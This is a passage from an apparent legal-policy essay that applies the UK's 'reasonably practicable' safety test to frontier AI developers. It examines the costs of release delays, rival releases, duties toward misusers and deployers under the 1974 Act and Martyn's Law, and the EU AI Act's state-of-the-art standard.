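The present test already allows some of what Fingleton wants. He asks companies and regulators to recognise the impact of significant delays when they compare costs and benefits. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, for instance, saved about £94m and nine months on a programme of work by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. The present test counts those savings because they were the Establishment's own, and the law would need to change only to count benefits to other people.

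39 Essex Chambers expects Recommendation 8, if enacted, to affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. The government has not said whether its promised definition will include 8(f).

The UK government also plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) consider national security, climate and economic growth in its work. It says that ONR cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power. In the summary of its response, the government makes a stronger promise, to give ONR a statutory objective to *further* those goals. An inspector who is allowed to consider growth can still decide that safety matters more, but an objective to further growth would require the inspector to explain why a decision held it back. Both versions concern ONR's decisions rather than the duty-holder's obligations. The plan still needs legislation.

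Stirling and Johnstone, in Policy Brief, complain that the government never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Any forgone benefit needs the same comparison. If a reactor opens a year late, the country does not lose the whole value of its electricity, because other power stations supply most of it at a different price. People waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. If the new model would give the public £5bn of value in three months and the old one gives £4.5bn, the delay costs the public £500m. Even when this is added to the developer's delayed revenue, the total cost is only about four times the benefit of the delay, so the developer has to wait.

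### Lives and growth lost by waiting

People who worry about delaying AI usually think the lost benefits would be worth far more than £5bn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advanced AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so every delay leads to more deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people now die every day.

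In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death always stays that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This compares launching immediately with never launching. The result depends heavily on how much life people would gain. If they gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

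Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when research makes slow but useful progress, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. He finds that it is often best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the system itself. A three-month delay to repair safeguards fits that advice quite well.

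Economic growth is a weaker reason for taking risks than longer life. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue or stop rapid AI progress if AI brings both faster growth and a chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Someone who is already comfortable has little reason to risk their life for more money. But Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. His later work on safety spending assumes that AI will arrive, so it does not show how long anyone should wait.

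If a regulator accepted these arguments for every release, the test would rarely require a delay. At £2.5m a death, the £1.25bn limit in the invented example is equivalent to 500 deaths, and about 500 people die worldwide every four minutes. If superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths, a developer could refuse the three-month delay even if it postponed that benefit by only five minutes.

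The developer would first have to show that its delay had any such effect. Most models are not superintelligence, and releasing one model later might not slow medicine at all if other models could do the same research. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human-level generality would quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world.

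Critics have also objected strongly to his conclusions. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for speed. Someone replied in the paper's defence that it studies one ethical view, which could form part of a more complex one.

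The ethical view in question counts only people who already exist, but so does the value of preventing a fatality, so a safety regulator has no reason to dismiss the view on that ground. The surgery comparison has a more serious weakness, because a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, with the old and the sick generally gaining more from an early launch than the young and healthy. An average over everyone hides that some people would have to take a gamble that is bad for them.

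### Lives on both sides

Treating lost lives as an ordinary cost creates a further difficulty. Suppose the £125m of harm prevented by the three-month delay consists of 50 deaths at £2.5m each, and that 100 patients will die because the model is not available to diagnose them. At the same value per life, their deaths count as a cost of £250m. Together with the late revenue, the delay costs £267.5m, or about 2.1 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the law would still require the developer to wait, even though the delay leads to twice as many deaths as it prevents.

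The disproportion factor is meant to favour safety over money, and it makes little sense when lives are at stake on both sides. If the regulator instead subtracts the patients' deaths from the deaths prevented, the delay causes a net 50 additional deaths, and no reasonable safety rule would require it. Lives that a model would save therefore belong on the safety side of the comparison, if the evidence for them is about as good as the evidence for the danger.

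British practice already partly supports counting lost benefits as costs, because a company must count any new risk that a precaution creates. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could clearly create such a risk. This is harder to argue for a model nobody has used yet, since withholding it leaves patients no worse off than before.

### A large enough promise

If promised benefits counted without limit, a developer could excuse almost any risk by promising enough. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, a company that expected a three-month delay to cost the world £1 trillion could refuse the delay unless it would prevent more than £100bn of harm, equivalent to about 40,000 deaths. The duty to reduce risk would be weakest for the companies with the most ambitious plans, which may well have the most dangerous models.

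This is one reason to keep safety assessments focused on harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the harm-based ISO/IEC Guide 51 priority over the broader ISO 31000 because protecting human life is the main aim in safety-critical work.

Supporters of counting benefits could reply that a developer would have to support its forecast with evidence such as clinical trials or measured savings, just as HSE expects a company to justify every cost it claims. This would rule out a vague promise to cure cancer. But the regulator would then have to judge economic and medical forecasts as well as safety evidence, and developers would have a strong incentive to make their forecasts optimistic.

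British radiation law deals with benefits separately from risk reduction. Under a process called regulatory justification, the government decides whether the benefits of a use of radiation to individuals or society outweigh the possible harm to health. Companies must then reduce the risks of a justified use as usual. Fingleton wants to drop the process for new light-water reactors because he thinks other stages already serve its purpose, and the government is looking for a faster way to complete it.

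A similar decision for frontier AI would let ministers consider the benefits to medicine and economic growth once, for a whole class of models, so that developers could not cite the same benefits again to avoid individual safeguards. It would work less well than for reactors, because one generation of models may be much more dangerous than the last. It also would not settle whether delaying a particular model by three months was worthwhile.

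### If a rival releases anyway

Another argument developers have against waiting is that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. This argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The baseline might be the tools people had before AI, the models already on the market, or the models rivals are about to release.

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Misuse of existing tools causes an average of £100m of harm a year. Either new model alone would raise this to £600m, and both together would raise it to £650m. Each developer could prevent all the harm its own model adds with a safeguard that costs £2bn a year.

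| Baseline | Yearly harm the model adds | Cost ÷ benefit of the safeguard | Result with a disproportion factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing tools | £500m | 4 | Developer must adopt |
| Existing tools and the rival's new model | £50m | 40 | Developer may refuse |

If each developer assumes that the other will release without the safeguard, both may refuse it, which would raise harm by £550m a year. If both adopted it, they would spend £4bn to prevent that harm. The cost would be about 7 times the harm prevented, so a regulator who considered the two developers together would require both to adopt it.

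British safety law has had little reason to deal with this problem, because a competitor's factory usually endangers different people. If a chemical works closes, its neighbours are safer even if a rival expands in another town. But two AI models can endanger the same people. *Ways of Working* counts only the duty-holder's own risk, which suggests that a developer should ignore its rival. A developer could answer that a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents, and that its own safeguard would prevent just £50m of harm.

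The argument that a rival will release anyway is more persuasive when the rival is careless. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, including a shift of work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. If a careful company waits and its customers move to a company with weak safeguards, the delay could increase the total risk. But to rely on this argument, the careful company would need evidence that the rival will release, and that its own release would not make the rival hurry. A regulator with power over both companies could make both wait, though it could do much less about a company abroad.

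A developer that discounts its model's risk because a rival would cause much of the harm anyway must, in fairness, discount the benefits too. If a rival's model would cause 90% of the harm, it would probably also provide about 90% of the good, and the public's £5bn loss from a delay would fall to £500m.

### A baseline that moves

Comparing each new model with the latest ones on the market also lets risk build up without anyone being responsible for the total. If every release increases the risk by 10%, each developer can call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

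OpenAI allowed for this kind of comparison in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

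A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents the gradual build-up but becomes less realistic every year. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular toxin, withholding a second model with the same knowledge prevents very little harm, however dangerous that knowledge looked in 2021.

A regulator could largely avoid both problems by including in the baseline only what nobody can take back, such as published research and model weights already downloaded. A developer could not then count a rival's unreleased model, or one that the rival could still withdraw or make safer.

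## What must a developer do about harm caused through misusers and deployers?

In *Edwards*, the National Coal Board controlled the roadway where the rock fell and could have supported its side. A model developer often does not control the last step to harm, because a criminal or a deployer (a business that uses the model, often inside its own product) may take it. The 1974 Act makes firms responsible for some work they hand to contractors and for equipment they supply to other workplaces, but neither rule fits a general-purpose model neatly. A 2025 law on terrorist attacks at public venues is a closer precedent for deliberate misuse.

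### The contractor in the tank

*R v Associated Octel* concerned a fire in June 1990 at Octel's chemical plant in Ellesmere Port. As The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) recounts, a contractor's employee was cleaning the lining of a tank with acetone, which he kept in an old paint bucket, when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The flash fire burned him badly. Octel made contractors get a permit for every job, but the prosecution produced evidence that the permit system was a formality. Octel had given the man protective clothing and a mask, but no special lamp, closed container or forced ventilation.

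Octel argued that section 3 did not apply because it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked. In 1994, the High Court had accepted a similar argument in *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*. It held that if a firm leaves a contractor to do a job in its own way, the job is wholly the contractor's undertaking.

The House of Lords rejected Octel's argument in 1996. Lord Hoffmann explained that section 3 imposes a duty on the employer to conduct its own undertaking, or business, safely, rather than making it answer for somebody else's wrong. Octel's business of running a chemical plant included having the tank repaired, so Octel had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions the contractor needed to work safely. XpertHR's *Employers liable under HSW Act for risks caused by contractors* describes this as a duty that an employer cannot delegate.

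When a court asks what was reasonably practicable, it still considers the firm's control, because a firm cannot take a precaution that is beyond its power. But the firm can no longer avoid the question by showing that somebody else was doing the work.

### Does section 3 cover a model developer?

*Octel* is most useful against deployers. A hospital that uses a model to suggest drug doses is treating its own patients, so it could not argue that the dosing was the developer's business. The hospital is in Octel's position, and the developer is more like the contractor.

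A developer also has an undertaking of its own. If it hosts a model, its computers produce every answer that customers receive. Read literally, section 3 could protect a stranger whom a customer might injure with the model's help. Publishing a model's weights is also part of the developer's business.

However, the section protects only health and safety, so it would not cover a fraud that caused purely financial loss. Most leading developers are also based abroad, and it is doubtful how far the Act applies to decisions they make there.

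It is also unclear whether section 3 requires precautions against crime. In its explanatory notes (2025) to the law on public venues, the government said no existing legal duty to consider terrorist attacks applied across the range of premises the law would cover. If section 3 already required such precautions everywhere, much of the new law would have been unnecessary. But HSE tells employers that their controls on workplace AI should address cyber security threats, many of which come from criminals. A prosecutor could use that guidance to argue that the 1974 Act covers some deliberate harm, though a developer would have a good argument that Parliament normally deals with such threats in specific legislation.

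### Is a model an "article for use at work"?

Under section 6, anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must make it safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, whenever somebody at work is using it. They must also carry out the necessary tests, tell customers what the article is for and how to use it safely, and send them new information if a serious risk becomes known. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks. This duty would suit AI well, since a developer may not know what a new model can do until it investigates.

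The difficulty is whether an AI model counts as an "article". *General interpretation of Part I*, section 53 of the Act, defines the term as "plant" designed for people to use at work, or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances, but the definition does not mention software. It does cover plant that people also use outside work, so a developer could not avoid the duty merely because people also used its model at home.

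The ministerial answer that section 6 applies to AI software does not fully settle the question. The peer who asked had listed AI that controls physical things, AI that designs articles, and AI that supports human decisions, and the reply on Parallel Parliament did not distinguish between them. It dates from June 2018, before hosted general-purpose models were in wide use, and would not bind a court. In reply to a later question about what section 6 testing had been done on AI software supplied to it, the Department for Work and Pensions described its general approach to AI but no particular test.

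The definition of "supply" creates another problem, because it covers only sale, lease, hire and hire-purchase. A subscription to a hosted model resembles hire, but the customer never takes possession of anything. A free download is none of the four, so a website that only passed on free weights probably would not be a supplier, though the developer might still have duties as the designer.

| How people get the model | Does section 6 apply? |
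| --- | --- |
| Inside a factory robot | Probably, as a component of plant, unless more specific product law applies |
| As a hosted service for office staff | Uncertain, because it may not be "equipment" |
| As a free download for businesses | Uncertain for the designer, and unlikely for a site that passes it on |
| As a chatbot that a criminal uses at home | No, because nobody is using it at work |

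Section 6's role is further reduced because HSE applies it only where no more specific product safety law applies. HSE is contributing to a government review of product safety that includes AI. It also plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, which could settle how inspectors treat a hosted model.

### Foreseeable misuse and written promises

Section 6 has two limits that would be useful in a law written for AI. First, a supplier can disregard a danger if it shows that the circumstances giving rise to the danger could not reasonably have been foreseen. A developer could hardly use this excuse for jailbreaks in general, since people try them on every prominent model. The developer might have a better case if a model helped with an attack in a field where nobody had expected it to be useful.

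Second, the duty covers only matters within the supplier's control, and a customer can take over part of it. Under section 6(8), the customer must promise in writing to take specified steps sufficient to make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The promise relieves the supplier of its duty to make the article safe, but only as far as is reasonable given the terms. The supplier must still carry out its tests and research and provide safety information.

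An AI company's ordinary terms of use would probably fail this test. A promise not to use a model for anything illegal does not specify any steps, and a criminal would readily make it. A drug company could give a much stronger undertaking. In return for a model that answers questions about toxic chemicals, it might promise to limit access to named staff, record what they ask and report any misuse. The developer could reasonably rely on those promises until it had reason to think the company was breaking them.

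A British firm that imports a machine designed abroad has less protection, because it cannot use the rules on control and written undertakings to avoid responsibility for what the foreign designer did. This gives the regulator somebody in Britain to pursue. The rule would work for a robot shipped to Britain, but it is hard to say who imports a model that stays on a server in California.

### What venues must do about attackers

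Parliament passed the *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* after the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people in 2017. People often call it Martyn's Law, after one of the victims. Its main duties are not yet in force. In *Martyn's Law*, Elder (2026) expected them to take effect in spring 2027.

Most covered premises that can expect 200 or more people at once will need procedures for an attack, so far as is reasonably practicable. Staff must know how to evacuate people, move them somewhere safer inside, lock the doors and tell everyone what is happening. Larger premises and events, generally those expecting 800 or more people, must also have reasonably practicable measures to make an attack harder or less deadly, such as monitoring the site and controlling who enters. The people responsible for them must document how the procedures and measures should reduce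 the risk, and send the document to the regulator, the Security Industry Authority.

The regulator can fine a smaller venue up to £10,000 and a larger one up to £18m or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator can also restrict or stop an event if necessary to protect people. A larger venue that ignores a formal notice commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

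The Act's version of the test is looser than HSE's. The Home Office (2026) explains in its statutory guidance that "reasonably practicable" means proportionate, and it lets a venue consider what it can afford. HSE requires gross disproportion and disregards a firm's finances. A court might not accept the Home Office's reading, but under the Act a venue can use compliance with the guidance as evidence that it met its duty.

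The 2025 Act also puts a lighter burden of proof on the venue, because the regulator must be satisfied that the venue probably broke the rules before fining it. If Parliament copied that Act for AI, it would give up the reversed burden of proof in section 40 of the 1974 Act.

### A duty about crime without guilt for the crime

The offences and fines in the 2025 Act concern a venue's own preparations, so a venue can break the Act even if nobody ever attacks it. If a venue complies fully and is still attacked, the attacker alone is guilty of murder. The Act gives victims no new right to compensation, though they can still sue for negligence.

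The same structure would work for AI. A regulator could penalise a developer for having no system to detect misuse, whether or not a customer had misused the model. If a customer defeated a good system and killed someone, the developer would not be guilty of the killing. This answers the objection that a safety duty would unfairly make developers responsible for what criminals choose to do.

Parliament can impose stricter liability. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords upheld a company's conviction for polluting a river. According to Estates Gazette, an unknown person had opened the tap on the company's diesel tank, which had no lock, and the fuel ran down a drain into the water. The company's offence was causing the pollution, and its liability did not depend on whether a lock would have been reasonably practicable. According to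 the case digest of the same name, the Lords reasoned that whether someone caused the harm depends on the rule under which the law assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for strict liability is closer to this approach than to the 2025 Act.

*Catastrophic Liability* draws a similar conclusion from nuclear law. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and the paper argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm from misuse. But the nuclear rule, as the paper describes it, depends on inadequate security. It therefore supports holding a developer liable for a theft of weights it could have prevented, and perhaps for misuse it made easy, but not for every crime committed with its model.

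The comparison with venues has weaknesses too. A model might make an attacker more capable, which a concert hall does not, so the case for a duty is in that respect stronger for AI. A developer would also owe its duty to people anywhere in the world, whereas a hall mainly protects people who come to it. In the Home Office's example, a theatre considers the crowd in the square outside after a show, but the theatre need not look after people in the square once the audience has gone.

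Venues also do not have to estimate how likely an attack is. Under the Act, they assume that one could happen anywhere and consider what would reduce the harm if it did. This approach, like HSE's for risks it cannot measure, is reasonable for cheap precautions such as door locks and staff training, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to withhold a model.

### Four ways to lose control

How much a developer can do depends on how people get access to its model.

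| Case | Who can act | Possible measures | Cost to legitimate users | When to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer misuses a hosted model | The developer | Refusals, monitoring, identity checks, closing accounts | Mistaken refusals and less privacy | Before release, then continuously |
| A deployer removes safeguards | Both | Safeguards that cannot be switched off, contract terms, inspections, ending access | Less freedom for specialists | Before granting access, then while it lasts |
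| A firm fine-tunes the model | The firm, and the developer if it hosts the work | Screening the new training data, testing the changed model | Delay and the price of tests | Before each changed version goes into use |
| Anyone can download the weights | The developer before release, and mostly users afterwards | Removing dangerous training data, testing without safeguards, a hosted trial first | Later access or a less capable model | Before release |

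**Misuse of a hosted model** is the easiest case to regulate because the developer can see the requests and change its safeguards the next day. The main problem is that few customers are criminals. Suppose that 100 of a model's 10 million customers would misuse it, and that a filter stops 90 of them but also blocks 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. If each blocked customer costs the developer £50 a year in lost business and the filter costs £1m a year to run, the total is £6m a year. If the filter prevents an average of £500,000 of harm a year, it costs 12 times the harm it prevents, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer may decline to use it.

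The developer would then have to consider a better version of the filter. Suppose that it can check the identity of the blocked customers for £5 each, and that this restores access to 90% of the legitimate ones and none of the criminals. The checks cost £500,000 and the remaining lost business another £500,000, so the total cost falls to £2m. The ratio is now 4 and the developer must adopt the filter. Neither sum includes the customers' own annoyance, because HSE's draft checklist counts only the company's costs. A regulator that ignored it entirely could require filters that greatly inconvenience biologists and doctors.

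**A deployer that removes safeguards** may have a good reason. For example, a security company may need a model that will attack the company's own test network. The developer can decide which safeguards a customer may switch off and whether the customer must first give a detailed undertaking. It can also end access if the customer breaks that undertaking. *Octel* suggests that an approval form nobody reads would be inadequate. If a developer relies on deployers' promises, it should check at least some of them, and more often where the model is more dangerous.

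The deployer knows things that the developer does not, such as whether its users are trained chemists or anonymous members of the public. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for a deployer's well-hidden lie, or to excuse a deployer for switching off a safeguard just because the developer allowed it.

**Fine-tuning**, or further training on a firm's own data, can weaken a model's refusals even when the firm does not intend it. Section 6 offers a sensible rule here. A supplier need not repeat somebody else's tests if it can reasonably rely on the results. A firm that uses a model unchanged could often rely on the developer's tests, but a firm that has retrained the model has a different model, and the old results may no longer apply. (EU law has its own rules on when a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.)

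The cost of new tests depends on who designs them. Suppose that 1,000 firms fine-tune a model, and that testing would prevent an average of £4,000 of harm at each. If each firm has to design its own tests for £50,000, the cost is 12.5 times the harm prevented, and each may refuse. If the developer spends £2m on tests that each firm can run for £3,000, the cost to each firm is 0.75 times the harm prevented, and every firm must run them. The developer's £2m is half of the £4m of harm that the tests would prevent, so a regulator could reasonably expect the developer to pay. The developer might recover the money through its prices.

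**Released weights** are the hardest case because the developer cannot take them back. People can remove the safeguards, copy the result and run it without monitoring. The developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but it cannot make anyone heed the warning or switch versions. The decision to publish is entirely within the developer's control, even if later misuse is not, and under *Edwards* the developer should compare the risk with the sacrifice before making that decision. It should also test the model as a misuser would run it, with the safeguards removed.

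As a precaution, a developer could release a model's weights in stages. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, that people will discover any such flaw within a year of use, and that misusing it would do £50m of harm a week. The developer can stop the misuse after one week if it hosts the model, but the misuse continues for three years, or 156 weeks, if it has released the weights.

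Expected harm, hosted for a year first: 1% × £50m = £0.5m

Expected harm, weights released at once: 1% × £50m × 156 = £78m

A year-long trial on the developer's own servers would therefore prevent £77.5m of harm on average. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to run the trial unless it cost more than £775m.

The trial disadvantages people other than the developer. Some researchers need the weights to study how a model works. Hospitals and law firms may want to run a model on their own computers to keep confidential records in-house, and small companies may not want to depend on a supplier that can raise its prices or withdraw the model. British regulators would leave most of these losses out of the developer's calculation, so many supporters of open models would think the test too harsh on open release. The trial would prevent much less harm if equally capable weights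 were already public, since only the model's marginal risk would count.

### Who should carry the duty?

Oliritchie and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would put most of the duty on developers, and California's statute also concentrates on them. This approach suits dangers that come from the model's general abilities, such as help with a biological weapon, because those dangers are much the same in every product built on the model.

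Other dangers depend on the setting. A model that is occasionally wrong about drug doses may be harmless in a quiz app but deadly in an intensive care unit. HSE's existing work on AI mostly concerns employers that use it, on the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. Relying on this principle alone is a weak approach because a developer and a deployer often create a risk together.

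Habli and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety cases, which cover a model's capabilities apart from any particular use, from "downstream" ones, which cover a system in its setting. Their scheme links both in a single argument, so that a claim about the model supports a claim about, say, the hospital system that contains it. Overlapping duties of this kind, which Carnegie UK also favoured, are normal in British safety law. After *Octel*, a plant's owner and its contractor can both have a duty over the same repair.

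But an overlap can fail if each side relies on the other. Suppose misuse of a model through one large deployer's app would do £10m of harm a year. The developer and the deployer could each install a filter that costs £10m a year and stops 90% of the harm. Either filter alone prevents £9m of harm, so the ratio of cost to harm prevented is 1.1 and the filter is clearly required. If one filter is already there, a second prevents at most another £0.9m, a ratio of about 11, and the company that would install it may refuse. If each company assumes the other will install a filter, both may refuse, and neither prevents any of the harm.

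The second filter could be worth even less than this. It would stop 90% of what got past the first only if the two failed independently. If both companies use the same model to screen requests, a trick that gets past one filter will probably get past the other.

The 2025 Act deals with a similar problem at shared premises. People who share responsibility for a venue must co-ordinate so far as is reasonably practicable. At larger venues, someone who has some control but is not responsible, such as a landlord, must co-operate. The Home Office gives the example of a gallery that wants to put concrete planters outside as a barrier against vehicles. The landlord must consider the request and co-operate so far as is reasonably practicable. The gallery can delegate tasks, but it keeps its legal responsibility.

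A developer could co-ordinate in this way with a few large deployers, but not with the thousands of small firms that sign up online. For the small firms, it would have to publish which risks its own safeguards cover and which it leaves to the deployer. A regulator could add a default rule that neither side may rely on the other's safeguard without written confirmation and some evidence that it works. In the example, the developer and the deployer would each have to install a filter until one of them could show that the other already had. This would give them a reason to talk to each other, since doing so could save £10m.

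## How does the test differ from the EU's state-of-the-art standard?

A developer that sells its model in the European Union must also comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act measures safety mainly by what is technically feasible and by the "state of the art", meaning the best methods established at a given time. It contains little about cost, so it can require safeguards that a developer could refuse in Britain. It can also let a developer stop adding safeguards when British law would require more.

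### Two regimes in one Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or medical devices, whereas a model has systemic risk because of its capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). *Catastrophic Liability* gives the example of a high-risk system that assesses job candidates, where the underlying model may pose systemic risks even during training.

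Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The provider must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The article does not mention cost, and it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information.

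Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, which include most frontier models. The provider must evaluate its model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The phrase "state of the art" applies only to the evaluation. The duty to mitigate has no qualification, so a provider cannot tell from Article 55 alone when it has done enough.

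### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives a fuller answer. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks from its model. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do and sometimes on estimates of risk. It decides in advance how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

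The chapter suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse requests and giving access in stages. These safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and the provider must account for how it releases the model.

The Code also contains a principle of proportionality, under which a provider should assess and mitigate larger risks more thoroughly. Unlike the gross disproportion test, this principle does not require anyone to compare the cost of a particular safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A provider can apparently stop adding safeguards under the Code once the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, whereas ALARP would still require it to adopt any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

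### The position in December 2026

Article 55 already applies to new models, but Article 9 does not yet apply to anyone. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models placed on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But it may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the planned staffing of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended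 at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Article 9 and took effect on 27 July. According to its preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9 or Article 55.

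It did add a prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The wording of this prohibition is closer to the British test. If a system is not meant for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider may sell it only with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. So a provider cannot defend a safeguard that fails merely by showing that nobody has a better one.

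Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies another firm's model generally becomes a provider too if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties. A British-style duty would require the firm to do what it reasonably could about the danger, however little computing power it used.

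The rules for high-risk systems depend on the new use instead. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then help by sharing documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This is much easier than getting a customer to give the detailed written undertaking that section 6 of the 1974 Act requires.

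### Three meanings of "state of the art"

In 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the best-known account of what phrases like "state of the art" can mean, in a case about a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act left too much to officials. It upheld the Act and distinguished three standards that German lawmakers use for technical safety.

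| Standard | What a company must do | Does cost matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Follow what most practitioners accept | Indirectly, because practitioners rarely adopt what they think is poor value |
| State of technology | Use the most advanced methods that work, even if few companies have them | Often, but for the industry rather than one company |
| State of science and technology | Take every precaution that current science considers necessary | No |

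The first standard is the easiest to enforce because an official only has to find out what practitioners generally accept, but it always lags behind the best methods. The second avoids this lag but requires officials to judge technical disputes themselves. The "best available techniques" standard in pollution law is similar, and EU law counts a technique as available only if the industry could use it on economically viable terms.

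The Atomic Energy Act used the third standard. If scientists considered a precaution necessary and engineers could not yet build it, officials had to refuse the reactor a licence. The court still accepted some risk. Once experts could practically rule out a disaster, citizens had to live with the uncertainty that remained at the limits of human knowledge.

It is unclear which meaning of "state of the art" applies under the AI Act. In 2022 the Commission drafted a request for technical standards that defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability", based on consolidated findings and not necessarily including experimental research. That definition falls between the first two standards. The Code of Practice sets a higher standard, the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond what providers accept as best practice. The developer of a frontier model could therefore have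 to do more than the maker of a hiring tool, even though the same phrase applies to both. The forefront may also be hard to identify for frontier models, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of these models.

The phrase also leaves the question of cost open. The EU's data protection law requires companies to consider both the state of the art and "the costs of implementation" when they choose security measures, which suggests that lawmakers regard the two as separate. Article 55 mentions only the state of the art. A developer facing an extreme cost could still rely on proportionality, a general principle of EU law that limits what authorities may demand, but it would have little guidance on where that limit was.

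### The Commission's case against the British wording

EU institutions argued about cost in safety law long before AI. In 2005 the Commission sued the United Kingdom, then a member state, over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in section 2 of the 1974 Act. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It lets member states limit employers' responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events whose consequences the employer could not have avoided with all due care.

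In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission objected that a British employer could escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate. It pointed to the directive's preamble, which says that safety should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations". It added that Britain and Ireland had asked for the "reasonably practicable" wording during the negotiations and been refused.

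The UK replied that the directive did not require a risk-free workplace and that it let each country decide how to hold employers liable. It also argued that its system was strict, because British courts ignored an employer's finances and because criminal penalties deterred employers more than damages, which they could insure against.

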